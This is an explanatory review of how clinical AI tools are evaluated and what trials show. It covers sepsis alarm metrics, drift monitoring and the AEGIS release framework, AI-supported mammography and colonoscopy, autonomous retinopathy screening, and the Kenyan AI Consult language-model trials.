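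In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) show how much the result depends on the method of counting. They tested the new version, without local adjustment, on 31,951 stays at three hospitals around Boston. The usual method uses each patient's highest score, taken from the eight hours before sepsis for patients who developed it and from the whole stay for everyone else. This method gave an AUC of 0.86 and six false alarms for each true one.

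Tuttle and colleagues then evaluated the model as a clinician would experience its alarms. For every hour of a stay, they checked whether a recent high score was followed by sepsis within the next eight hours. The average AUC fell to 0.62, and there were 24 false alarms for each true one. The usual method had made the model look better partly because it ignored false alarms that came long before sepsis. Patients without sepsis also typically left within five hours, which gave the model little time to raise a false alarm about them. The 24 false alarms can include repeated alarms about the same patient, so the ratio doesn't mean that 24 patients without sepsis were flagged for each patient with it.

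Hospitals often silence repeated alarms to reduce the burden on staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated silencing further alarms for eight hours after each one, the AUC dropped to 0.53. Under this rule, an early false alarm could suppress a later correct one.

A model's measured performance also depends on which patients are included and how the condition is defined. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) covers 198,494 encounters at nine Massachusetts hospitals. Depending on which of three standard definitions was used, between 2,366 and 5,832 of these involved sepsis, and the model's AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. Under the definition used to train the model, the AUC was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. The overall figure was probably raised by emergency visits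 that ended with the patient going home, which made up two-thirds of the encounters, because patients with minor problems are fairly easy to score as low risk.

### Language models on real records

Developers train language models on text from a vast number of sources, so the models are not obviously tied to any one hospital. But each hospital's patient records have their own templates, abbreviations and gaps. A model that does well on tidy vignettes may do worse when it has to find the relevant facts in such records.

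In *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models in clinical decision-making* (*Nature Medicine*, 2024), Hager and colleagues tested models on the records of 2,400 real patients who had come to an emergency department with abdominal pain and had one of four common conditions, such as appendicitis. The models had to request examinations and tests before making a diagnosis. They diagnosed less accurately than physicians, often failed to follow treatment guidelines and had trouble interpreting laboratory results. Changing the order of the same information could also change the diagnosis.

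Those results are now mainly of historical interest because the models were open models based on Llama 2, from 2023. More recent systems have done much better on records of emergency patients, as in the MIRA experiment and the comparison at Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. The 2,400 cases also came from Beth Israel Deaconess, so part of the improvement from 2024 to 2026 was on one hospital's records. That doesn't show that the newer models perform equally well on other hospitals' notes.

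In Chen and colleagues' staged replays, potentially harmful decisions on the way to an acceptable diagnosis were nearly twice as common on American hospital records as on published written cases. This gives some reason for caution, but the patients also differed, so the messier hospital records may not explain the whole difference.

### Local validation before launch

Even after a model has been externally validated at four hospitals, a fifth can't be sure how well it will perform there. Michigan used an alarm threshold of 14; with Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. Regulatory approval doesn't remove this uncertainty either. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends local validation whenever the patients, equipment, image processing or workflow differ materially from those in development.

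Dutta and colleagues' study is a good example of hospitals testing a model on their own patients before deciding whether to switch on its alarms. The hospitals first trained the new Epic model on about 250,000 of their own encounters from early 2023. They then ran it silently from March to August 2024, storing a score for each patient every 15 minutes without showing it to clinicians. At a threshold that caught 82% of cases, 11% of the alarms were true and the median warning time was 3.4 hours.

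A silent run also keeps the model's alarms from affecting the diagnoses it is judged against. A live alarm can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and many definitions of sepsis depend partly on those orders. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this can make a model look more accurate than it is. A live alarm can also make a model look less accurate, if a true alarm leads to treatment so early that the patient never meets the definition and the alarm counts as false.

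Small hospitals will find local validation harder. To measure a sensitivity of around 60% to within 10 percentage points either way, a hospital needs about 92 patients with sepsis. If 3.3% of stays involve sepsis, as in Tuttle and colleagues' study, it needs records from about 2,800 stays. Narrowing the margin to 5 points takes about 11,000 stays. Rarer conditions require more, and someone has to establish the correct diagnosis in every case.

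### Data drift and repeated checks

A model that passes local validation can become less accurate later because of data drift, for example if the hospital buys a new scanner or takes over a clinic with older patients. Most approved devices are locked, so they can't adapt.

Hospitals need different checks for two kinds of drift. In covariate shift, the inputs change. For example, the average patient gets older, and a hospital can detect this by comparing this month's data with last year's. In concept drift, the relationship between the inputs and the outcome changes. Suppose doctors used to order a lactate test only when they suspected sepsis, and the hospital then makes it routine for everyone admitted. A test order is now a weak sign of risk, but a model trained on the old records still gives patients a higher risk score for it. To detect this reliably, the hospital has to compare the model's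 predictions with patients' outcomes.

Drift is a warning sign but does not prove that a model is failing, according to a Newsbeast article. A model may still work well when patients are slightly older. It can also stay accurate on average while getting worse for one group or one type of scanner. For this reason, the gastroenterology review recommends checking subgroups, as well as false alarms and how often clinicians override the advice. *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology* says hospitals also need a way to return to the previous version or work without the AI.

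Dutta and colleagues checked their model every week for six months and found no drift, but that is a short time for a hospital system.

### AEGIS: four release decisions and an alarm

Regulators let manufacturers agree on some changes with them in advance, but they leave open which measurements should trigger an update or a withdrawal. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026), published in *npj Digital Medicine* in October by researchers mainly at Sweden's Karolinska Institutet, proposes rules for deciding this. The framework retrains a model as new data arrive, then separately assesses whether the new version is fit for release and whether the version already in use is still safe.

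For the release decision, AEGIS tests each new version on a fixed set of patients and applies its rules in order of seriousness. In the sepsis example, the main rules were these:

| Decision | Trigger |
|---|---|
| Reject | Sensitivity below 65% |
| Clinical review | Sensitivity below 66%, specificity below 60%, or sensitivity more than 1.5 points below the first version's |
| Conditional approval | A drift score between 0.30 and 0.70 |
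| Approve | None of these |

The drift score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how far the distributions of 34 measurements have moved from the earlier data. It covers only covariate shift. The alarm applies to the version already in use. In the sepsis example, it went off when that version failed on the latest data and the drift score exceeded 0.90. A new version can be rejected while the alarm is on, in which case the version in use may be unsafe and the hospital has nothing to replace it with.

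Afdideh and colleagues tested the rules on public data from intensive care patients at two hospitals. The first version of the model and five updates all used the first hospital's data and passed. Data from the second hospital produced a drift score of 0.41 and a conditional approval. The researchers then corrupted 25,000 records, which cut sensitivity to 43% and led to a rejection with an alarm.

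AEGIS sent a version with a sensitivity of 70.2% to clinical review because that was 2.1 points below the first version's 72.3%. Oddly, it approved the next version, whose sensitivity was lower still at 69.7%, because the data had also set off the alarm about the version in use. Afdideh and colleagues argue that a risk in the field strengthens the case for releasing an acceptable replacement. That is reasonable if the old version is failing, but it means the release decision and the alarm are less independent than the framework's description suggests. It would also be safer to have a clinician review a replacement that has got worse.

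The most useful test for hospitals measured how much data the drift score needs, using undistorted data. With batches of 500 patients, the score crossed the 0.30 threshold every time the batch came from the other hospital and never when it came from the same one. With batches of 200, it detected the other hospital only 11% of the time, and with batches of 100 it never did. A small unit could use a drifting model for a long time before it had enough patients for the score to detect the drift.

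In the second example, the model outlined tumours in brain scans from 2,601 people, some taken before surgery and some after treatment. Here a new version also had to match the last released one on the fixed test set. The seventh update raised the overlap with experts' outlines to 0.742, and AEGIS rejected all five later updates, which scored between 0.698 and 0.723. Some of these would have passed earlier, since the third update was accepted with 0.690. The rule prevents a slow decline in quality, but one lucky result could block later versions that are just as good.

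AEGIS has not yet run in a hospital, and its thresholds are illustrative. The sepsis model used measurements from each patient's entire stay in intensive care, including the length of the stay, which is unknown until the patient leaves. The experiment therefore tests the decision rules but gives no evidence that the model could warn anyone in time. The framework also assumes that every new record comes with a correct diagnosis, but in Dutta and colleagues' data, one accepted definition of sepsis gave more than twice as many cases as another.

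### From stored data to a working clinic

Retrospective validation runs a model on data that a hospital has already collected. Because the patients have already been treated, this method can't show whether a clinician would have believed the model's advice, acted on it in time or done something harmful because of it. It also can't show whether a clinic could have produced usable data.

Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness, had performed about as well as specialists on stored photographs. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede et al., 2020) describes its use at 11 clinics in Thailand, where nurses took the photographs, often in rooms they couldn't darken properly. In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of the 1,838 images because their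 quality was too low to grade.

The refusals were a form of containment, since they kept the system from judging images unlike those it had been tested on. But a patient whose image it rejected had to see a specialist, which could mean travelling to another hospital on another day. Nurses were frustrated when they could see nothing wrong in a rejected photograph, and some discouraged patients from taking part because of the possible journey. The system also had to upload each image, so slow internet connections held up the queue. Sensitivity and specificity calculated from stored photographs would not have revealed these problems.

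Sepsis alarms can also be accurate without helping patients. An alarm that catches 60% of sepsis cases may speed up treatment for fewer than 60% of those patients, because doctors may already have started it or may have stopped reading the alarms. Some patients without sepsis may also get antibiotics they don't need. Wong and colleagues followed more than 200,000 encounters with the alarm switched on, but they had no comparison group, so they could not tell whether it prevented any deaths.

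## Trials of single-purpose tools in routine care

A randomised trial has the comparison group that the sepsis studies lacked. Researchers assign the software to patients or clinics at random, so a later difference between the groups probably comes from the software and how staff used it. According to Sánchez, the single-purpose tools with the strongest evidence of benefit from such trials are those used in breast screening and colonoscopy.

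### The MASAI trial of breast screening

Researchers in the Swedish MASAI trial, the source of the earlier example of sensitivity and specificity, randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms between April 2021 and December 2022. In the standard group, two radiologists read every examination without AI. In the other group, software gave each examination a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read those with a low or intermediate score and two read those with a high score, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains.

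This arrangement cut the radiologists' reading by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Double reading of 1,000 women takes 2,000 readings, and a 44% cut leaves 1,120, so roughly seven women in eight had a single reader. (The sum ignores the extra readings needed when radiologists disagree.)

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

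| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The figures in the first row come from an expert position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. Screening with AI found the additional cancers without causing many more false alarms. In an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, radiologists called back 2.2% of women when using AI and 2.0% when not, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

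At least one radiologist still read every examination. In The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*, Gommers gives this as a reason the trial doesn't support replacing radiologists with AI.

### What "12% fewer" interval cancers means

An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Radiologists missed some of these cancers on the mammogram, and others were still too small to see. Interval cancers tend to be more aggressive than those found at screening, so their number is a good measure of how well a screening programme works.

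The trial mainly tested whether AI-supported reading was non-inferior to double reading, meaning no worse by more than a margin the researchers set in advance, in this case 20%. The standard group had 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women, so a 20% increase would be one additional interval cancer for about every 2,800 women. Testing for non-inferiority makes sense when the new method saves work, because a hospital might welcome equal results from far fewer readings.

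The AI group had 82 interval cancers and the standard group had 93. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just below the limit of 1.20, so AI-supported reading passed the test. The result does not show that AI-supported reading reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes 1. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. If the two methods were equal, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time.

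Lund University's announcement lists "12 per cent fewer interval cancers" among the findings. The figure is accurate for the women in the trial and is the best single estimate of the effect, but the main test established only that the interval cancer rate is not much higher with AI. The European position paper calls the reduction non-significant. By a rough calculation, a trial would need about 590,000 women in each group, about 11 times the size of MASAI, to have a good chance of confirming a true reduction of 12%.

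The AI group also had fewer interval cancers of the more worrying kinds. It had 75 invasive cancers compared with 89 in the standard group, 38 large or more advanced tumours compared with 48, and 43 of the more aggressive subtypes compared with 59. Gommers and colleagues present these differences as descriptive. Because one tumour can be invasive, large and aggressive, the three counts overlap and are not separate pieces of evidence.

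Earlier tests on stored images had raised hopes of a larger effect. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, ran an AI system on the mammograms that had preceded 429 interval cancers in southern Sweden to see which it could have caught. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the software used in MASAI correctly classifies about half of interval cancers, yet interval cancers in MASAI fell by only 12%. One reason may be that radiologists dismissed some of the software's correct marks, and another is that MASAI used part of any improvement to do without a second reader for most women.

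### Did the software find cancers that mattered?

The rise in sensitivity is less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.031), although it was a secondary result. Interval cancers count as missed in this trial's measure of sensitivity, but most of the increase came from the extra cancers found at screening. If the AI group's interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, its sensitivity would still have been about 78%.

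AI-supported reading found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers. The other 1.2 would have been found later or would never have caused harm. Finding a harmless cancer is called overdiagnosis, and it leads to treatment that can't help the patient. The European position paper argues that overdiagnosis is not the main explanation, because most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That is encouraging, but some small invasive cancers also grow too slowly to cause harm.

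The next screening round should provide better evidence. If the software found dangerous cancers early, radiologists should then find fewer of them in the same women. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, says further studies should cover later rounds and cost-effectiveness.

MASAI also puts a limit on how much harm omission errors could have done. In the earlier eye-tracking experiment, readers were much more likely to miss a cancer when the software left it unmarked than when they worked without AI. Most women in MASAI's AI group had only one reader, who used the software's marks and had no colleague to catch mistakes. If omission errors had greatly outweighed the software's help, interval cancers would have risen noticeably, but the trial makes a rise of more than 18% unlikely. It can't show that omission errors were rare, because cancers found with the software's help could have offset them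 in the totals.

### Finding polyps during a colonoscopy

During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. Computer-aided detection highlights possible polyps on the live video, and the doctor decides whether each one is real and whether to take it out.

*Use of artificial intelligence improves colonoscopy performance in adenoma detection* (Maka, 2024) pooled 28 randomised trials with 23,861 participants. With AI software, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma rose by 20%, and the share of adenomas missed fell by 55%. In a larger review of 44 trials with more than 36,000 cases, reported by Inside Precision Medicine, doctors found at least one adenoma in 44.7% of patients with the software and 36.7% without it, or about one more patient in every 12 or 13.

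The software seems to help much less with the growths most likely to become cancer. ACP Gastroenterology's *AI-assisted colonoscopy does not improve detection of advanced neoplasias* (2024), which apparently describes the same larger review, reports no difference in the number of advanced growths per colonoscopy. An earlier review of trials published up to February 2023 also found little effect on larger, advanced lesions, and more unnecessary removals of harmless polyps, according to The Hospitalist (2023). A separate trial reported in ACP Gastroenterology's *Studies show mixed results for artificial intelligence during colonoscopies* (2023) found no improvement in identifying advanced growths. The reviews share many of their trials, so they are not fully independent evidence.

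None of these results shows that the software prevents bowel cancer. The trials counted what doctors found on the day, but an adenoma usually takes years to become cancer, if it ever does. Finding more adenomas may still help, because a removed adenoma can't become cancer. This argument is weaker when the additional adenomas are mostly small, because few of those would have become dangerous. Removing any polyp, even a harmless one, also carries a small risk of bleeding.

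The doctors in such trials also know when the software is on, since they can see its marks, and some may look more carefully as a result. Because the trials compare single examinations, they can't show whether doctors who use the software for years lose some of their unaided skill.

### Eye screening that needs no specialist to read the images

In MASAI and the colonoscopy trials, a doctor looked at every image. IDx-DR screens people for diabetic retinopathy without this step, and Sánchez gives it as an example of a narrow task performed without specialist review. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes how it works.

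A clinic staff member takes two photographs of each eye, and one algorithm checks whether they are good enough. If they aren't, the staff member can make up to three attempts, then widen the patient's pupils with eye drops and try up to three more times. A second algorithm looks for the usual signs of retinopathy, such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels and spots of bleeding, and combines them into a single result within seconds. It reports either that the patient has more than mild disease, in which case the patient should see an eye specialist, or that it did not detect more than mild disease.

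The containment is unusually tight. The program accepts one kind of photograph, gives three possible outputs (including "insufficient quality") and is meant only for adults not already diagnosed with retinopathy. Its maker, IDx, funded the study, but an outside firm held the locked software and kept IDx from accessing it or seeing any results until the data were final.

Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten American primary care clinics in 2017. The staff who took photographs for the program had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. Expert photographers then took wider, three-dimensional images of the same patients' eyes and scanned the thickness of their retinas. Readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded these images and scans. The comparison was demanding because the graders had better evidence than the program.

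For the 819 people with complete results, the counts based on photographs were as follows.

| | More than mild disease | Mild or no disease |
|---|---|---|
| Program detected disease | 173 | 65 |
| Program found none | 25 | 556 |
| Total | 198 | 621 |

The published sensitivity of 87.2% and specificity of 90.7% differ slightly from these counts because they come from a statistical model. The specificity also includes a correction for the high-risk patients whom the researchers recruited partway through. Most of the missed cases were less serious. The program identified 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease.

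The study by Abràmoff and colleagues is good evidence that the program's sensitivity is above 80% or so, and weaker evidence that it is above 85%, the target they say it exceeded. The estimate was above 85%, but its confidence interval runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, and the formal statistical test was whether sensitivity was above 75%. In addition, 40 people had no complete expert grading. If the program had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%.

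An almost identical version had reached 97% in the laboratory. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop to the trial's better reference images, less experienced photographers and less selected patients. The program could not grade the photographs of 4% of people. Google's retinopathy system rejected 21% of images in Thai clinics. The difference suggests that eye drops and repeat attempts can help a lot, although patients, cameras and quality standards probably differed too.

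A program built for one task can also miss signs of other diseases. Eleven people had an enlarged hollow at the optic nerve, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the program did not refer six of them. It also did not refer 13 of the 26 people with changes that can indicate macular degeneration. The program was not built to detect either condition, and the study was too small to measure reliably how often it misses them. But a specialist examining the same eyes might have noticed these signs, and a patient with a clear result could wrongly conclude that their eyes are healthy.

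An eye specialist still sees every patient whom the program refers, so a false alarm leads to an unnecessary appointment, but nobody checks the images of the 25 people whom the program missed. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* notes that the manufacturer takes on liability by contract, which it calls an exceptional arrangement. That liability usually falls to a named clinician.

The study had no comparison group and did not follow patients to see whether fewer lost their sight. The most plausible benefit is that more people get screened, since fewer than half of Americans with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye examinations. In ACCESS, a later randomised trial, autonomous AI screening raised the completion rate among young people with diabetes to 100%, according to *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*. Even a test that misses one case in eight will find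 disease in patients who would not have attended a more accurate examination.

Other companies have followed. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) covers three studies of a rival program, AEYE-DS, with more than 1,200 patients. Employees of the company that makes AEYE-DS wrote much of the paper.

### Rule-based advice in the patient's record

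Rule-based decision support has been tested in more trials than any of these image readers. *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) pooled 122 randomised or nearly randomised trials with 1.2 million patients and 10,790 clinicians. It excluded specialised diagnostic tools such as those for medical imaging. Most of the trials tested prompts in the electronic record, for example to prescribe a drug, order a test or give a vaccine.

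On average, the software raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points. The results varied widely, and the top quarter of trials reported improvements of 10 to 62 points. Thirty trials also reported clinical results, such as the share of patients who reached a target blood pressure, and the median improvement in these results was 0.3 points. In an editorial in the same journal, Sarkar called the systems' performance disappointing.

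Kwan and colleagues looked for features that might explain the differences. Systems that made doctors give a reason for declining the advice improved care by 4.8 points more than those that didn't. Systems that let doctors carry out the recommendation directly did 4.4 points better than others. Neither finding means every hospital should add such features, since pressure to comply could also increase commission errors when a rule is wrong. The strongest predictors, children's care and a low starting level of recommended care, still left most of the variation unexplained.

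A simpler explanation for the weak average is that clinicians ignore much of the advice. *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?* (Kouri, Yamada and colleagues, 2022) reviewed how often clinicians used these systems. The overall rate was 34.2%, according to Healthcare Economist's *How often do clinicians use computerized clinical decision support systems?* If that rate applied to Kwan and colleagues' trials, and all the benefit came from advice that clinicians used, the improvement in those cases would be about 17 percentage points. This estimate is rough because only 12.4% of otherwise eligible studies reported uptake.

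### Two recent trials: opioid use disorder and kidney disease

*Clinical Decision Support System for Primary Care of Opioid Use Disorder* (2025) randomised primary care clinics in three American health systems to receive software that recommended treatment for opioid addiction, or to go without it. The trial included 10,891 patients who had a diagnosis, a recent overdose or a high risk score. Within 30 days, 14.0% of patients in clinics with the software had an order for addiction medication or a referral for treatment, compared with 9.4% in the other clinics. Orders for naloxone, a drug that reverses an overdose, rose from 0.7% to 1.4%.

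The software led to more patients starting treatment, which was its immediate purpose. It made no difference to how many high-risk patients received a diagnosis, how many days of medication patients had, or the rates of overdose and death. Overdoses and deaths may be too rare in a trial of this size to reveal a modest benefit, so the result doesn't show that the additional treatment was useless.

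The second trial, reported in *Clinical Decision Support for Chronic Kidney Disease in Primary Care* (Zheng, Hui and colleagues, 2026), tested decision-support software at 30 primary care centres in Beijing. All the centres received training in kidney care, and half also received the software. Pop-up alerts warned doctors about missing diagnoses, unsuitable drugs and severe complications. Advice on starting drugs that protect the kidneys appeared only if a doctor clicked for it.

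Care improved a great deal over six months, with or without the software.

| | Software and training, start to six months | Training only, start to six months |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded diagnosis of kidney disease | 59.8% to 81.2% | 48.6% to 76.5% |
| Taking a standard kidney-protecting drug (RAAS inhibitor) | 46.0% to 61.3% | 44.2% to 59.7% |
| Taking a newer kidney-protecting drug (SGLT2 inhibitor) | 15.2% to 24.3% | 13.8% to 22.1% |
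| "Bad" cholesterol under control | 55.7% to 82.6% | 55.7% to 81.6% |

Zheng and colleagues found that training plus the software was not significantly better than training alone on any of these measures. Without the training-only group, these improvements would probably have been attributed to the software. The improvements exceeded the trends of the previous five years, so the training may have helped, but there were no centres without training for comparison.

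The doctors rarely used the optional advice, clicking for it 735 times, or about twice a week at each centre. In interviews, they said they trusted the software but hesitated to change treatment during short visits, because the protective drugs can cause side effects and bring no quick benefit that a patient can notice.

They found the drug-safety alerts most useful, and some prescribing looked safer. Among patients with poor kidney function, 5.2% took anti-inflammatory painkillers that can harm the kidneys at centres with the software, compared with 8.3% elsewhere. Use of metformin, a diabetes drug that can be risky when the kidneys are failing, was 16.3% compared with 24.2%. Both differences were statistically significant, but they compare the groups only at the end of the trial, so some of the gap could have existed before it. The researchers had planned to count hospital admissions over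 three years, but after these results they decided not to continue the trial as designed.

### Do bounded diagnostic tasks benefit most?

The AI tools that read images seem to have done better than those that gave advice in patients' records. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) reviewed 140 studies of clinicians and others working with AI and concluded that the benefits are clearest when the AI helps with specific, well-bounded steps and clinicians keep the final decision. However, their counts show almost no difference between kinds of task.

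| Kind of task | Studies | Positive results |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting diagnostic tests | 88 | 75 (85%) |
| Screening and triage | 20 | 17 (85%) |
| Choosing and planning treatment | 26 | 23 (88%) |
| Paperwork | 11 | 9 (82%) |

Some studies appear in more than one row. Diagnosis has the most studies, but its results are no more consistent than those for treatment. A "positive" result could mean greater accuracy, time saved or simply that users liked the software, and only four of the 26 treatment studies measured what happened to patients. Strong and colleagues did not assess the studies' risk of bias, and they warn that the overall figure of 86% is not an estimate of how well such teams work. By contrast, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* and describe the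 results of AI decision support as mixed, often for unclear reasons.

Part of the apparent advantage of image-reading tools comes from what researchers chose to measure. On the outcomes they directly target, the two kinds of tool made improvements of similar size, though the outcomes differ in kind. The colonoscopy software raised the share of patients with an adenoma found by 8 percentage points, and rule-based systems raised the share of patients receiving recommended care by an average of 5.8 points. Neither did much on measures closer to patients' health. Doctors using the colonoscopy software didn't find more advanced growths, and the median clinical improvement with rule-based systems was 0.3 points.

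The task still seems to matter, because some advice is much easier to act on. A doctor can look at a highlighted polyp and remove it within minutes, but following advice to start a kidney drug means persuading a patient who feels well to take it for years. Within the kidney trial, too, doctors valued warnings about immediate dangers and mostly left the long-term advice unread.

Better data are another possible explanation. Mammograms and retinal photographs come in standard formats, and IDx-DR rejects photographs it can't read, whereas medical records have gaps. In the kidney trial, only 38% of patients had a baseline result for a standard blood-sugar test. But missing data can't explain why doctors didn't open the advice, and none of these trials compared the same software on better and worse data.

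The effect of how clinicians review the output is also hard to isolate. MASAI gave radiologists AI advice and, at the same time, removed the second reader for most women. ScreenTrustCAD, a non-randomised study described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, kept both radiologists, hid the AI's result from them and used the AI as an independent third reader. It also found an improvement over conventional reading. IDx-DR was accurate with no one reviewing its images. Good results under three different arrangements suggest that the task and its standard images matter more than the form of review. But the diseases and outcome measures also differed, so only a trial that randomised the same software between arrangements could settle the question.

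Even MASAI can't show whether the radiologists' review improved on the AI's results, because the trial had no group in which the AI decided alone. Strong and colleagues' review included 67 diagnostic studies that compared clinicians with and without AI, and 36 of these also reported how the AI performed by itself.

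## Trials of language models in working clinics

In most vignette experiments, physicians did better with a language model than without one. Two large studies in Kenya, where a clinic network added a language model to its record system, tested whether a model also helps with real patients. A smaller study in Nigeria judged a model's advice more strictly, and its results raise doubts about how the Kenyan studies measured quality of care.

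### How AI Consult works

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have about three years of training and are not physicians, see most of the patients. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, a tool that checks the officers' notes while they work.

Five sections of the record trigger a check: the main complaint, the clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medicines. When the clinician finishes typing in one of them and moves on, the software sends the notes so far, without the patient's name or other identifiers, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The prompt includes a summary of clinical guidelines and examples of minor and serious problems. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action in less than three seconds on average.

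- Green means no concerns, and the clinician sees a tick.
- Yellow means a moderate concern, and the clinician can choose whether to open it.
- Red means a possible danger to the patient, and the clinician must acknowledge a pop-up before continuing.

The clinician can leave everything unchanged, even after a red alert, so AI Consult is at level A1 on Liu and Liu's autonomy scale. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a case in which the tool helped. A clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever had a cold. A yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate, so she listened to his heart and heard an abnormal sound. A specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

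Penda had to work out when its tool should interrupt clinicians. In an earlier version, clinicians had to press a button to get advice, and did so in only about 60% of visits. Penda then considered running the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Early prompts also produced too many red alerts about missing details in the patient's history, so Penda made that criterion less strict.

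### The 2025 quality-improvement study

Between January and April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits, although the paper's counts for the two groups add up to 39,579. The software ran silently for clinicians without access, so the researchers could see which alerts those clinicians would have received.

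A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 randomly selected visits without knowing which group each came from. During the main study period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, in relative terms, than those without it. Based on the published figures, raters found a diagnostic error in about 35% of visits without AI Consult and 29% with it, and a treatment error in about 57% without it and 49% with it.

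The raters often disagreed. Agreement between two physicians judging whether the same visit contained an error was 0.23 for diagnosis and 0.22 for treatment, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Random disagreement would mostly hide a real difference between the groups, so it doesn't undermine the result. A shared preference for fuller notes would be more serious, because clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer ones.

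Patients in the two groups reported similar outcomes. About 39% of patients answered a follow-up call eight days after the visit. Among them, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the other group were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Visits took longer with AI Consult, at a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0.

At first, clinicians mostly ignored the red alerts. The last alert in at least one category was still red in 35% to 40% of visits, whether or not the clinician could see it. Treatment errors fell by only 4% in the first month, which could have been chance. Penda then made the software faster, appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to promote it, and told clinicians how their response to alerts compared with their colleagues'. The share of visits that ended with a red alert fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed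 at about 40% among the others.

OpenAI paid for the study, selected the physician raters, and helped with the analysis and the writing. All but one of the 18 authors worked for OpenAI or Penda. Random assignment and blinded raters limit how much these ties could have influenced the results, but an independent trial was needed.

### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that trial, which ran at all 16 clinics from 22 April to 16 July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool but had no role in designing the trial or analysing the results. Two of the researchers held stock options in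 Penda.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research staff telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and physicians who didn't know which group each patient was in decided which cases counted as failures.

| | With AI Consult | Without AI Consult |
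|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Deaths or hospital admissions | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinical officers, the odds ratio for treatment failure was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). An odds ratio below 1 means lower odds of failure with AI Consult, but the interval includes 1, so the trial did not show that it reduces treatment failure. In absolute terms, the estimate was 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, and the data are compatible with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more.

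The notes did improve with AI Consult. Physicians reviewed 2,000 visits without knowing which group each was in, and the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high with AI Consult for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. The model cost about 4 cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. Unlike in the earlier study, the median visit was equally long in both groups, at 11 minutes.

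The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, which was a large effect to expect from advice that clinicians could ignore. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. His colleague Alastair Denniston also points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care patients would recover whatever the clinician did.

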